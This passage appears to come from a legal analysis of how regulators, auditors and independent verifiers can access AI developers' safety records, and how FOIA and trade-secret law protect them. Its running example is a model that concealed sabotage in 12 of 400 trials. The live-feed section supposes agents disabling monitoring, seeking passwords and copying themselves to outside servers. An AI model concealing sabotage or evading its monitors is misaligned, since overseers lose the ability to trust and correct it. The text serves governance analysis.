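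A company has less control over confidentiality when an agency demands its records. In *FCC v. Schreiber* (1965), an executive of the entertainment company MCA refused to give the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) business information unless it promised confidentiality. A district judge ordered him to comply but required the commission to keep the material secret. The Supreme Court removed that condition, reasoning that the FCC already had a procedure for requesting confidential treatment and that the judge should not have substituted his own view of when secrecy was necessary. A developer with a valuable testing method should therefore start by making a detailed request to the agency for protection.

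Attorney-client privilege is a valid ground for withholding a document. A developer could withhold a memo in which its lawyers assess its liability for a failed sabotage test, but not the test results attached to the memo.

### One closed set of experiment files

An agency might subpoena the files from one sabotage test that a developer finished in March on a model it has since released. The subpoena would cover the test code, the results of all 400 trials, the agents' transcripts and the report to management.

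This request would almost certainly succeed if the agency had authority over the subject. An AI safety statute could provide that authority. The FTC might already have it if the developer had told customers that the model passed the test, because the commission can investigate deceptive claims. The request is definite, and every file bears on whether the claim was true. The agency would not need to suspect that the claim was false.

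The developer might get the demand narrowed. If transcripts from 50 trials would settle the question, it could offer those first and ask to remove customers' data. It could also ask the agency to read the test code on the developer's own computers, though a judge would not necessarily require that. None of this is likely to defeat the subpoena, and the developer would probably do better to negotiate than to litigate.

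### Reports on every customer

A developer has a stronger legal position when the government repeatedly demands all of a company's data without suspecting the company of wrongdoing. In 2018 New York City passed a law to help it find illegal rentals. The law required home-rental platforms to send the city monthly data on short-term rentals, including hosts' names, addresses and earnings. In *Airbnb v. New York* (S.D.N.Y. 2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect.

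He found that the platforms had their own Fourth Amendment interest in these records, which they kept from competitors and which their users expected them to guard. In his view, the city had not shown why it needed a whole industry's records when it could subpoena information about suspicious listings. He also did not think the ease of copying electronic data made the demand reasonable. Airbnb settled in 2020 in return for a narrower law, which made reports quarterly and let platforms leave out listings rented for only a few nights.

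The government can sometimes require recurring reports, however. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large domestic cash transactions, above $10,000 at the time. The threshold mattered because it limited the reports to transactions more likely to interest investigators, and New York's law had no comparable limit.

Another judge on the court that decided *Airbnb* was more receptive to bulk collection. Wheely, a ride-hailing company that wants to compete on privacy, sued New York over a rule that makes such companies report where and when every trip ends. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against Wheely in 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), she found the industry closely regulated and thought the rule limited officials' discretion by fixing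 in advance who must report what, and when. She also relied on Wheely's ability to challenge the rule in state court without paying penalties in the meantime.

The Chamber, which supports Wheely's appeal to the Second Circuit, calls that last reason circular. Wheely can't ask a judge to narrow a particular demand, as a landlord or a motel can. It can only argue that the whole rule is unconstitutional, and if being able to make that argument made the rule constitutional, the argument could never succeed. This seems right, and it distinguishes *Wheely* from *Hudson Shore*, where landlords could dispute the scope of a demand.

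The city says it needs the data to monitor driver fatigue and investigate complaints. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that trip length would reveal fatigue just as well without the destination. It also points out that the reports arrive 30 to 60 days after a ride, which is slow for investigating a crash. The city could instead require companies to keep their records and subpoena the relevant one. But the Chamber overreaches when it suggests that warrantless searches normally require something like centuries of close regulation, since the quarries in *Dewey* had been under federal regulation for only 15 years.

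The brief dates from July 2026. If the Second Circuit affirms on the state-court ground, governments in New York will find bulk reporting rules much easier to defend, even for industries that are not closely regulated.

### Trackers on lobster boats

In *Thompson v. Wilson*, a lobsterman challenged Maine's requirement that federally permitted lobster boats carry a GPS device that reports their position as often as once a minute. Maine imposed the requirement after an interstate fisheries commission told its member states to track these boats. The lobsterman, Frank Thompson, objected that the device also tracks him on personal trips in the boat. The trial court ruled against him in 2024, and the First Circuit did so in 2025.

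The First Circuit applied the three-part *Burger* test for closely regulated industries. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to how the court handled necessity. According to Cato, the court required Maine to show that some kind of warrantless search was necessary, but the method the state chose only had to serve its interest reasonably. That reading would make a live feed much easier to justify, because an agency that proved it needed occasional surprise checks could then choose continuous monitoring. Cato also notes that a federal tracking warrant lasts at most 45 days and a Maine warrant at most 60, while Thompson's tracker has no end date. The comparison is imperfect because those warrants cover criminal suspects, but *Burger* did require an adequate substitute for a warrant.

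The Liberty Justice Center, which supports Thompson's petition to the Supreme Court (No. 25-1105), argues that even closely regulated businesses must have a chance to object before they comply. This is hard to reconcile with *Patel*, which treated the test for such businesses as separate and more relaxed. Even the Chamber of Commerce, which is unsympathetic to inspectors, accepts in its *Wheely* brief that closely regulated businesses have no such right.

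Cato also argues that forcing Thompson to mount and power a government tracker is a seizure, because it takes control of part of his boat, and that an exception for searches cannot authorize a seizure. If courts accepted this, a regulator that installed monitoring software on a developer's servers would face the same objection. The regulator could avoid much of that objection by letting the developer send the logs from its own system.

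### Hans on data that officials keep

Hans thinks the inspection cases are a poor guide to all these disputes. The doctrine developed from cases about officials who visited one building, looked for one kind of problem and left. A company that uploads its records gives the government information about thousands of people, which officials can store, combine with other data and reuse for other purposes.

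His example is the New York taxi commission, whose rules Wheely is now challenging. In 2014 it released trip data in response to a freedom-of-information request, after disguising the numbers that identified each cab and driver. A computer scientist reversed the disguise, and a graduate student then traced celebrities' journeys using photographs of them getting into cabs. None of the passengers had a say. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their Fourth Amendment claim to information they give a business, so only the business can object. The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine later in 2018, when *Carpenter v. United States* required a warrant for a phone company's records of a customer's movements.

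Hans wants courts to require narrow tailoring, so that an agency collects only the data its purpose requires. Because courts might not do this, he also wants agencies to adopt privacy rules on what they collect and how they reuse it. Courts have not adopted his test, but Engelmayer raised similar objections to the Airbnb law a year later.

### A live feed of agent logs

A regulator might require a developer to transmit everything its research agents write and do, as it happens and with no end date. There is a serious case for this, because an agent that starts copying itself to outside servers could finish within hours, long before anyone drafted a subpoena. The regulator could also compare the developer's reports with a record that its staff had no chance to edit.

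The developer would answer that the feed covers all its research, not just the dangerous part. Officials would see failed training methods, plans for the next model and perhaps customers' files that agents had used as test material. The Court in *Morton Salt* was concerned about demands with little connection to the inquiry. Most lines in these logs would concern routine debugging, and a judge would have no specific request to narrow. *Airbnb* is therefore a better guide than *Morton Salt*, and a court following its reasoning would probably reject the unrestricted feed.

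*Thompson* would help the government only if frontier development were closely regulated, which it probably isn't yet. The government would have one advantage that Maine lacked, because an AI agent's log does not show where a person sleeps or whom she visits. The developer's claim would rest mainly on its interest in its own business papers. Courts have protected that interest less strongly than people's movements, although Airbnb won an injunction on that basis.

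A narrower feed would have a much better chance. The developer could keep complete, tamper-evident logs and automatically send the regulator only specified events, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, trying to obtain passwords or contacting a server it had no permission to use. The regulator could then subpoena the surrounding logs. Banks similarly report cash transactions above $10,000, but a monitor can't recognize sabotage as reliably as a bank can count dollars. If the monitor misses an event, the regulator gets no report, so officials would need to test the monitor, perhaps by asking the developer to plant known violations.

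Congress could also make the duty expire after, say, 60 days unless the regulator justified a renewal to a judge. The developer could contest each renewal with evidence of the problems found through the feed. Officials would need a strict rule against using the logs for antitrust or tax investigations. They would also need strong security, because a single archive of several laboratories' research would be a very attractive target for thieves.

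### Models and safety tests before release

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the NSA access to a model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reported that developers would have to provide this access and information before a covered model's first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other designated officials.

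The demand for information looks like the demand for reports in *Morton Salt*. Congress would supply the authority, and test results on cyberattacks are plainly relevant to a review of cyber capabilities. The demand for "information about training" is most open to challenge. A list of biology datasets would be relevant, but a full account of how the developer made training cheaper might have little to do with weapons. Regulations that named the required documents would largely solve this problem.

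Access to a model fits the subpoena cases less well, because an official who queries it obtains answers that did not exist in any file when the demand arrived. If the NSA sends its questions to the developer's servers, the intrusion is limited and the developer can record what the agency did. If the NSA takes a copy of the weights, it holds the developer's most valuable secret, and the developer could argue that the copying is a seizure of property as well as a search. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* said the NSA would get "full access", which could mean either arrangement or both.

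A court would probably uphold access through the developer's servers as a reasonable search, provided that the developer could contest the scope first. But court review would be slow compared with the market, and a developer that spent four months disputing a dataset might lose more from the delay than from handing the data over, even if it won. The bill lets a developer deploy if the government misses its deadline, but that would be little help if the deadline were counted only from when the NSA had everything it asked for. Congress could let the safety review begin on the undisputed material while a judge decided within days whether the NSA could have the rest.

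The government could also defend the bill as a condition of sale. Its position would be stronger than a state's under a simple disclosure law, because the developer would receive permission to deploy in return, and the information concerns a hazard in the product it wants to sell. That is close to the bargain in *Monsanto*, the pesticide case. The developer would invoke *Horne*, the raisin case, but pesticides seem a better comparison for a model that might help someone make a weapon. The pesticide comparison would be weaker for a model that merely used a lot of computing power, so much of the defense depends on how the regulations define a covered model.

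The choice of reviewer also affects the takings question. MeriTalk reported Gottheimer's view that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA has the clearances, but it also conducts intelligence operations and might use a model for purposes unrelated to the review. Such use would strengthen the kind of takings claim that the Supreme Court left open in the Dow case. An agency that kept a copy of the weights for its own operations would be getting for free a product that other customers pay for, even though it would not be a competitor in the usual sense. The bill would be considerably easier to defend if it restricted the NSA to the safety review and required it to delete its copy afterwards.

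Limiting who else receives the model would also help. Rep. Josh Gottheimer said in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, which his office issued in June 2026, that developers must share dangerous models with "relevant critical infrastructure entities" as well as the government. A power company might have good reason to test its defences against a new model before criminals get it. But it would be a private company, possibly with commercial ties to a rival developer, and the model's developer would want an enforceable promise of secrecy from each such company.

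The rule on substantial modifications could make the reviews almost continuous. If a developer updated its model every month and each update counted as substantial, the 60-day reviews would overlap and the NSA would always have one under way. Each review would still concern an identified model and have a deadline, so a developer could contest a single review, whereas Wheely has to challenge the whole programme. The developer would have a stronger objection if the Commerce Department treated every minor update as substantial.

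## Private reviewers acting under a legal mandate

The NSA is part of the government, so the Fourth Amendment plainly applies when it demands a model. But Illinois and the FRONTIER Act rely mostly on private reviewers. A developer that invokes the amendment against an auditor has to show that the auditor is in effect the government's agent, even though the developer chose and pays the auditor.

### Drug tests on the railroads

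The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which railroad unions challenged federal rules on drug and alcohol testing. The rules required railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents, and allowed them to test breath or urine in other situations, such as when a worker had broken certain safety rules.

The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered both the required tests and the optional ones. A railroad that carried out a required test acted "by compulsion of sovereign authority". The optional tests were harder to classify because nobody had ordered them, but the Court found that the government had encouraged them and wanted to share in the results. The government had overridden state laws and union contracts that might have prevented the tests, forbidden railroads to bargain away the power to test, and reserved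 a right to receive certain results. Workers were also not free to refuse.

The Court then upheld all the tests, even though they required neither a warrant nor suspicion of the individual worker. It reasoned that an impaired crew can kill many people before anyone notices a problem, and that the rules left railroads little discretion over whom to test. So a developer that proves its auditor is a government agent must still show that the audit is unreasonable.

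### Chosen by the developer or sent by an agency

An Illinois developer that refuses to hire an auditor risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The risk of such a penalty looks like compulsion under *Skinner*.

There are two good replies. First, the railroads searched their workers, who had no say, whereas an Illinois developer opens its own files to a firm it has picked. Second, the state does not tell the auditor which files to request. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), Medicaid rules required nursing homes to have committees of doctors review whether patients still needed their current level of care. Patients whom the committees wanted to move to cheaper care argued that the state was responsible for those decisions. The Supreme Court disagreed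 because the doctors had applied professional standards that the state did not set. An auditor who asks for 400 transcripts when 50 would do arguably makes the same kind of professional judgement.

Federal securities law has required public companies to hire independent accountants since the 1930s, and courts have not generally treated those audits as government searches. The Illinois audit is close to that model, but it could stop resembling it if the state began telling auditors what to look for or regularly collected their notes.

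Even if a court applied the Fourth Amendment, the Illinois audit would probably survive. The government may order a company to write a report on its own compliance, as it did in *Morton Salt*, and requiring an independent expert to write the report is a fairly modest extension. The attorney general also has to sue to collect a penalty, so a judge would hear the developer's objection before the developer paid anything.

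The case for treating an IVO as a government agent is much stronger. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the government licenses the IVO and approves its methods. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. It must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The government can also obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, and these might include transcripts that officials would otherwise have to subpoena. This access is very similar to the right to test results that mattered in *Skinner*.

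If an agency hires a firm and sends it to a laboratory, the firm is clearly acting for the government. The developer did not choose the firm and cannot dismiss it. It is less clear whether the statute lets the agency send a private firm.

### Contractors at Stauffer's gate

The Clean Air Act let the head of EPA "or his authorized representative" enter a plant to inspect it. In March 1980 the agency tried to inspect a Stauffer Chemical plant in Tennessee with a team that included employees of a private contractor. Stauffer would admit the contractors only if they signed an agreement not to disclose its trade secrets. They declined, and the whole team left. EPA then obtained an administrative warrant that covered the contractors, but Stauffer refused to honor it, arguing that a contractor could not be an authorized representative.

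Stauffer was litigating the same question over a plant in Wyoming. The Tenth Circuit ruled for the company in 1981, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in the Tennessee case in 1982. But the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *Bunker Hill Co. v. EPA* (1981), which concerned a company in Idaho. So EPA could send contractors into factories in some parts of the country but not in others under the same statutory provision.

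The Supreme Court took the Tennessee case but did not resolve the disagreement. In *United States v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1984), it held that EPA could not reargue the question against Stauffer on essentially the same facts after losing to the company in the Wyoming case. In *United States v. Mendoza*, decided the same day, the Court held that a party generally cannot stop the government from rearguing a question the government lost to someone else. Stauffer was therefore protected in Tennessee, but another chemical company there would have had to rely on the Sixth Circuit's reading of the statute.

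Stauffer's worry was legitimate because the criminal penalties in the federal Trade Secrets Act apply to government officers and employees and do not, by their terms, cover a contractor's staff.

Congress dealt with both problems in a 1987 amendment to another pollution law, the Clean Water Act. The amendment expressly includes "an authorized contractor acting as a representative of the Administrator" among authorized representatives. Such a contractor who knowingly discloses confidential information commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. That is a good model for an AI statute. If the statute used vaguer words, the agency would be in a weaker position than EPA was, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

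The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids Stauffer's argument. It expressly requires that the auditor and the IVO have access, and it puts an IVO's subcontractors under the same confidentiality duties as the IVO. But the clause that gives the government access to unredacted reports mentions only the Under Secretary and the Attorney General. An office short of specialists might want an outside biologist to read a report on weapons risks, and the developer could object that Congress never authorized the office to share the report with outsiders. Congress would prevent that dispute by adding a few words to the clause.

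The bill also has no counterpart to the criminal penalty for contractors. An IVO that breaks its obligations can lose its license, and the developer could sue for breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret. A reviewer who deliberately stole a secret for a competitor's benefit would commit a crime under existing federal law, but one who carelessly revealed one at a conference probably would not.

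### What the FRONTIER Act would open

The annual audit in section 4(c) applies to a developer that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework. The auditor must have timely access to all the materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for that purpose, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published.

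In return, the developer may impose security protocols, such as requiring the auditor to read on the developer's premises, forbidding copying and restricting note-taking. These measures must serve a listed purpose, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but the clause does not require them to be reasonable or proportionate. A developer could let an auditor read 400 long agent transcripts in a locked room without a notebook. The auditor could argue that this effectively denied it access, but could cite little in the text to support this. The clause also does not expressly require the auditor to report the restriction, but the report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so a careful auditor would probably mention it there.

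Section 5(e) also requires the very largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to give an IVO what it reasonably needs for its assessments and continuous monitoring. The developer's security protocols for this access must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on removing model weights from the building would easily meet that standard, but a ban on taking notes about failed safety tests would be difficult to justify if the developer could protect its method by checking the notes before they left.

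The permitted purposes are narrow, though. Section 4(c) also lets a developer protect cybersecurity, national security and public safety, but section 5(e) doesn't mention them. This looks like an oversight, because a developer should be able to control who copies a test transcript that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, even if the transcript has no commercial value.

Section 5(e)(3) requires the IVO to describe in its report any material limit on its access. This requirement may help reviewers more than the tailoring rule, since it works without a lawsuit. If a developer withholds the code for its sabotage test, the Under Secretary learns within months that the IVO accepted the result without examining the method. The public may also learn this, subject to the redaction rules.

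The licensing terms give an IVO more reason to insist on seeing the developer's evidence, and perhaps to ask for more than it needs. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. Merely recording that the developer withheld evidence is not enough to qualify for this exception.

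Neither section provides a quick way to settle a dispute over access. An IVO can refer a refusal to the Attorney General, who can sue for the bill's daily penalties. The developer would then get a hearing, but the risk of those penalties might lead a cautious developer to surrender a file it was entitled to withhold. Congress could fix this by adding precompliance review.

**Ad hoc assessments, section 5(h).** The Under Secretary may require an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check that a developer has corrected a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. In the sabotage example, officials who doubted that the model had failed only 12 times in 400 trials could have an IVO rerun the test. The IVO would need the test code and the model, because the old transcripts would not be enough to repeat the test.

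This power makes the IVO look most like a government inspector, because an official decides that the review will happen and why. The clause does not specify who selects the IVO, how much notice the developer gets or how often the Under Secretary may use the power. If a court thought the Fourth Amendment applied, the developer would argue that this leaves officials too much discretion. The developer could probably ask a federal court to review the order, but the bill does not stop penalties from accruing in the meantime. A written order naming the model, the reason and the records required would make the clause much safer.

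### Illinois and two California designs

The Illinois audit clause resembles section 4(c), and Latham & Watkins lists nearly the same security protocols, but the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the whole act. The firm describes a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary, whereas the House bill also names staff and systems. An Illinois developer might therefore argue that it has to produce documents but need not make its engineers available for interview or let the auditor query a model. That reading seems too narrow for an audit that has to assess internal controls, but the developer would have some basis for it.

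California legislators proposed two designs in 2025 that put much less pressure on the developer. The original version of SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Each organization's plan would have to explain how it would audit models and get developers to disclose risks, so the plan would set the terms of access. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with a state agency and let the public report misconduct, but it would not require any developer to undergo an audit.

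| Text | Duty to have a review | Reviewer's access | Who vets the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | Yearly, for large developers | What is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security protocols | Nobody beforehand; the bill sets competence and independence rules |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Continuous, for very large developers | What is reasonably necessary, under narrowly tailored protocols | The Under Secretary, by license |
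| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028, for large developers | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security protocols | Nobody beforehand; the act sets competence and independence rules |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | None; developers volunteer | Follows the certifier's approved plan | The attorney general, by designation |
| California AB 1405 | None | No right of access | A state agency enrolls auditors |

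A developer that volunteered under SB 813 would have a weak Fourth Amendment claim because it would have consented to review in return for a benefit. But a developer that expected the certifier to find something serious would have little reason to volunteer. Illinois avoids that problem by requiring review for every developer above the threshold, which gives developers a stronger constitutional argument against it.

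Vetting auditors matters because the developer pays them. SB 315 and section 4(c) forbid the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But an auditor that wants next year's contract may still be lenient. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent such conflicts. A state could assign auditors itself and let developers pay into a common fund, which would remove much of the commercial pressure but also make the auditors look much more like government agents.

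### The objection to private regulators

A developer might also argue that the government may not hand regulatory power to a private body. The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours that bound everyone else in the trade. The Supreme Court rejected this as delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because the private parties could have interests opposed to those of the businesses they controlled. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

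*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied this distinction to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private company administers the fund and estimates how much money it will need, which helps determine what telecommunications carriers must pay. The challengers argued that this gave a private company the power to tax. The Court disagreed, six to three, and the majority held that the company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, makes the policy it must follow and can revise its estimates, and carriers that disagree with the company can appeal to the FCC.

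An IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is a bigger job than estimating a budget. There is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risks. According to Akerman, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that even the more limited Illinois audit would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Computer and Communications Industry Association asked Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. In December 2026 its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the panel that Keith covered that legislators should define what an audit measures, perhaps using international standards.

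The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem through licensing and supervision. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, which distinguishes them from the coal producers in *Carter*. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments, approves every element of an IVO's plan, can order a check of a finding, and can revoke the license. An IVO recommends corrections but cannot fine a developer or take a model off the market. The Attorney General must go to court to seek a penalty, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to issue an emergency order.

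Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, prefers competing verifiers to a fixed testing method because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. That is a sensible reason to leave methods to specialists, but the Constitution requires the government to make enough of the decisions itself. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", and if the rules left "acceptable" risk almost undefined, each IVO would be setting policy as well as applying it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said an earlier draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. His concern also applies to supervision, because a few officials who gave approval without real scrutiny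 would be poor evidence that the government was in control.

The bill also lacks the appeal the carriers had. A developer must respond to an adverse report and publish a redacted version, but it has no right to ask the Under Secretary to overturn the finding first. Appeals courts have disagreed about private powers of investigation. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a private horseracing authority could not investigate and punish people in the sport if a federal agency reviewed its actions only afterward, while the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the same law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. An IVO has less coercive power than the racing authority, and an appeal to the Under Secretary would further strengthen its legal position.

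The government's control over a reviewer answers the delegation objection, but under *Skinner* it is also evidence that the reviewer acts for the state. The government would struggle to argue in one case that an IVO was subordinate to the Under Secretary and in another that it was a purely private firm. Congress would do better to accept that the Fourth Amendment may apply to IVOs and write the access rules accordingly. Illinois has less of this problem because its auditors only report on compliance and the state does not direct them.

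### NetChoice's objection and the supporters' reply

The technology trade group NetChoice objected on trade-secret grounds to the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. The Washington Examiner quoted NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, as warning that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, replied that going without IVOs would be riskier than relying on them.

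Steinhauser's reply covers the need for review but not how to keep the secrets safe. The bill's security protocols address part of Hedger's complaint. The thresholds in the introduced version address the part about entrepreneurs, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not a typical start-up. OpenAI, which had backed the Illinois bill, endorsed the federal audit requirement in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that outside audits had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

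NetChoice's worry is more persuasive when applied to the records a reviewer keeps. Section 5(l) requires both the developer and the IVO to retain the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years. These records could help the government find out later why an IVO approved a dangerous model. But the requirement is hard to reconcile with the developer's right to stop an IVO from copying files, and an IVO with several clients could accumulate the safety research of competing laboratories in one archive. The Under Secretary must write rules for handling sensitive information, and could let an IVO meet its retention duty by keeping an index and a digital fingerprint of each file while the developer stored the originals. An investigator could then confirm that nobody had altered the originals, and a break-in at the IVO would expose much less information.

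## What regulators must keep secret

The government may soon hold a copy of a developer's secrets, as an IVO's archive already does. Suppose the FRONTIER Act passes and an IVO reports to the Under Secretary of Commerce on the secret sabotage test, in which a model concealed its sabotage in 12 of 400 trials. If the Under Secretary asks for the test code and transcripts, the Commerce Department will have the premise of the test, the failure rate and details of how the developer monitors its models. The department must also by law answer anyone who asks to read its records.

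### The criminal ban

An official who leaks the file could go to prison for up to a year under the Trade Secrets Act, and would lose their job. Besides trade secrets, the act covers a company's processes, operations and style of work, and confidential figures on its income and spending. According to the text in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trade Secrets Act*, the act binds federal officers and employees and a few other groups, such as private-sector staff on loan to an agency under a federal exchange programme.

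Prosecutors must prove the official knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. A jury is therefore unlikely to convict an official who attaches the transcripts to the wrong email by mistake, though the developer would lose as much as it would from a deliberate leak.

The act also bans only disclosures "not authorized by law". Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a law firm's note for AI companies, warns that a new transparency statute could authorize disclosure. Some older statutes already do, such as the one that lets the National Transportation Safety Board publish accident data containing trade secrets. Others add their own bans, such as the one that stops the Food and Drug Administration from revealing how a company makes a drug. A developer therefore has to check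 the statute governing the agency that wants its file.

### A request for the file

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Courts in Washington, D.C. define a trade secret more narrowly under FOIA than the Defend Trade Secrets Act does, limiting the term to secrets connected with making a product. A dispute over a safety test would therefore probably depend on whether the test is "confidential".

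For 45 years, courts usually asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food-stamp payments, and a grocers' association fought the release. The Court ruled for the grocers, six to three, holding that information is confidential at least when it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Baker Botts presents the assurance as part of the test, but the Court left open whether a company without one loses protection. Justice Stephen Breyer, in partial dissent, would still have required genuine harm to the company's interests.

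The change matters most for the incident log. A bare list of incidents is worth little to competitors, so the old test might have forced an agency to release it. Now the agency can probably withhold the log if the developer keeps it private and the agency promised to do the same.

Since 2016, Congress has allowed an agency to withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit treated the protected interest as the company's commercial or financial interest, which brings back part of the older question about harm to the company. But the D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency can often avoid having to show harm by arguing that the law forbids disclosure.

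### Stopping a release

If the Commerce Department decided that Exemption 4 did not cover the failure rate, the developer would normally hear about it before the journalist did. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to follow roughly these steps:

1. The developer marks confidential passages when it submits them, or soon afterwards. At many agencies the marking expires after ten years.
2. When someone requests a marked passage that the agency may have to release, the agency notifies the developer.
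3. The developer explains in writing why the passage should stay secret. It may have only a few working days.
4. If the agency disagrees, it sends its reasons and a release date, which leaves the developer time to go to court.

A company's right to sue to stop an agency from releasing its records comes from *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler held government contracts and had to file reports on its employment of women and minorities. When the government planned to release some of them, the company sued. The Supreme Court held that Chrysler could not use FOIA to block the release, because FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The company also could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that break the law, including decisions to release information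 in violation of the Trade Secrets Act.

The Court also held that a regulation authorizes disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the required procedure. An Under Secretary therefore could not make the sabotage file public through an internal memo.

In such a case, the judge normally reviews the agency's reasoning with some deference, based on the record the agency had. A developer whose objection was brief and vague may be unable to add the missing details later. If the agency withholds the file and the journalist sues, the judge decides the question afresh. The developer can then join the case, as the grocers did in *Argus Leader* after the Agriculture Department chose not to appeal.

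### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would remove most of the case-by-case confidentiality review for an IVO's work. Section 5(r) exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA if the Under Secretary receives them under section 5, so an official would not have to decide whether each transcript was confidential, and the developer would not have to object each time someone requested one.

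However, the exemption does not cover incident reports or the quarterly risk summaries, which developers file under section 4, or the unredacted copies they send when they redact a publication. Protection for these would depend on Exemption 4. Developers would have a good case for the incident reports and summaries, because the bill lets them submit these "confidentially", which looks like the assurance that mattered in *Argus Leader*.

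Section 5(n) gives the Attorney General the same access as the Under Secretary, but the FOIA exemption in Section 5(r) refers only to material disclosed to the Under Secretary. A requester could therefore try to get the material from the Justice Department. Also, since 2009, any new law that exempts records from FOIA has had to cite the FOIA paragraph that recognizes such laws, and Section 5(r) cites only FOIA as a whole. A court would probably respect what Congress plainly intended, but adding the citation would be easy.

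Section 5(n) gives a right of "access", which need not mean a copy. FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If officials read the transcripts on the developer's servers and kept no copies, a requester could ask for little except the officials' notes. This approach would not work for the IVO's report, because the report always goes to the Under Secretary.

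The bill itself sets few security requirements. Section 3(c)(5) requires the Under Secretary to write rules for submitting reports securely, processing sensitive information and protecting trade secrets, but sets no minimum standard. Section 4(g)(3) is stricter about incident reports and risk summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. An IVO's report would usually reveal much more than a risk summary, so it is odd that the bill leaves the need-to-know rule for IVO reports to regulation.

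These clauses may change. Trahan released a new summary of the bill on 19 November but had not released the full revised text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Since the revised bill would leave stricter state laws in force, state offices could keep collecting their own safety reports under their own secrecy rules.

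### California and New York

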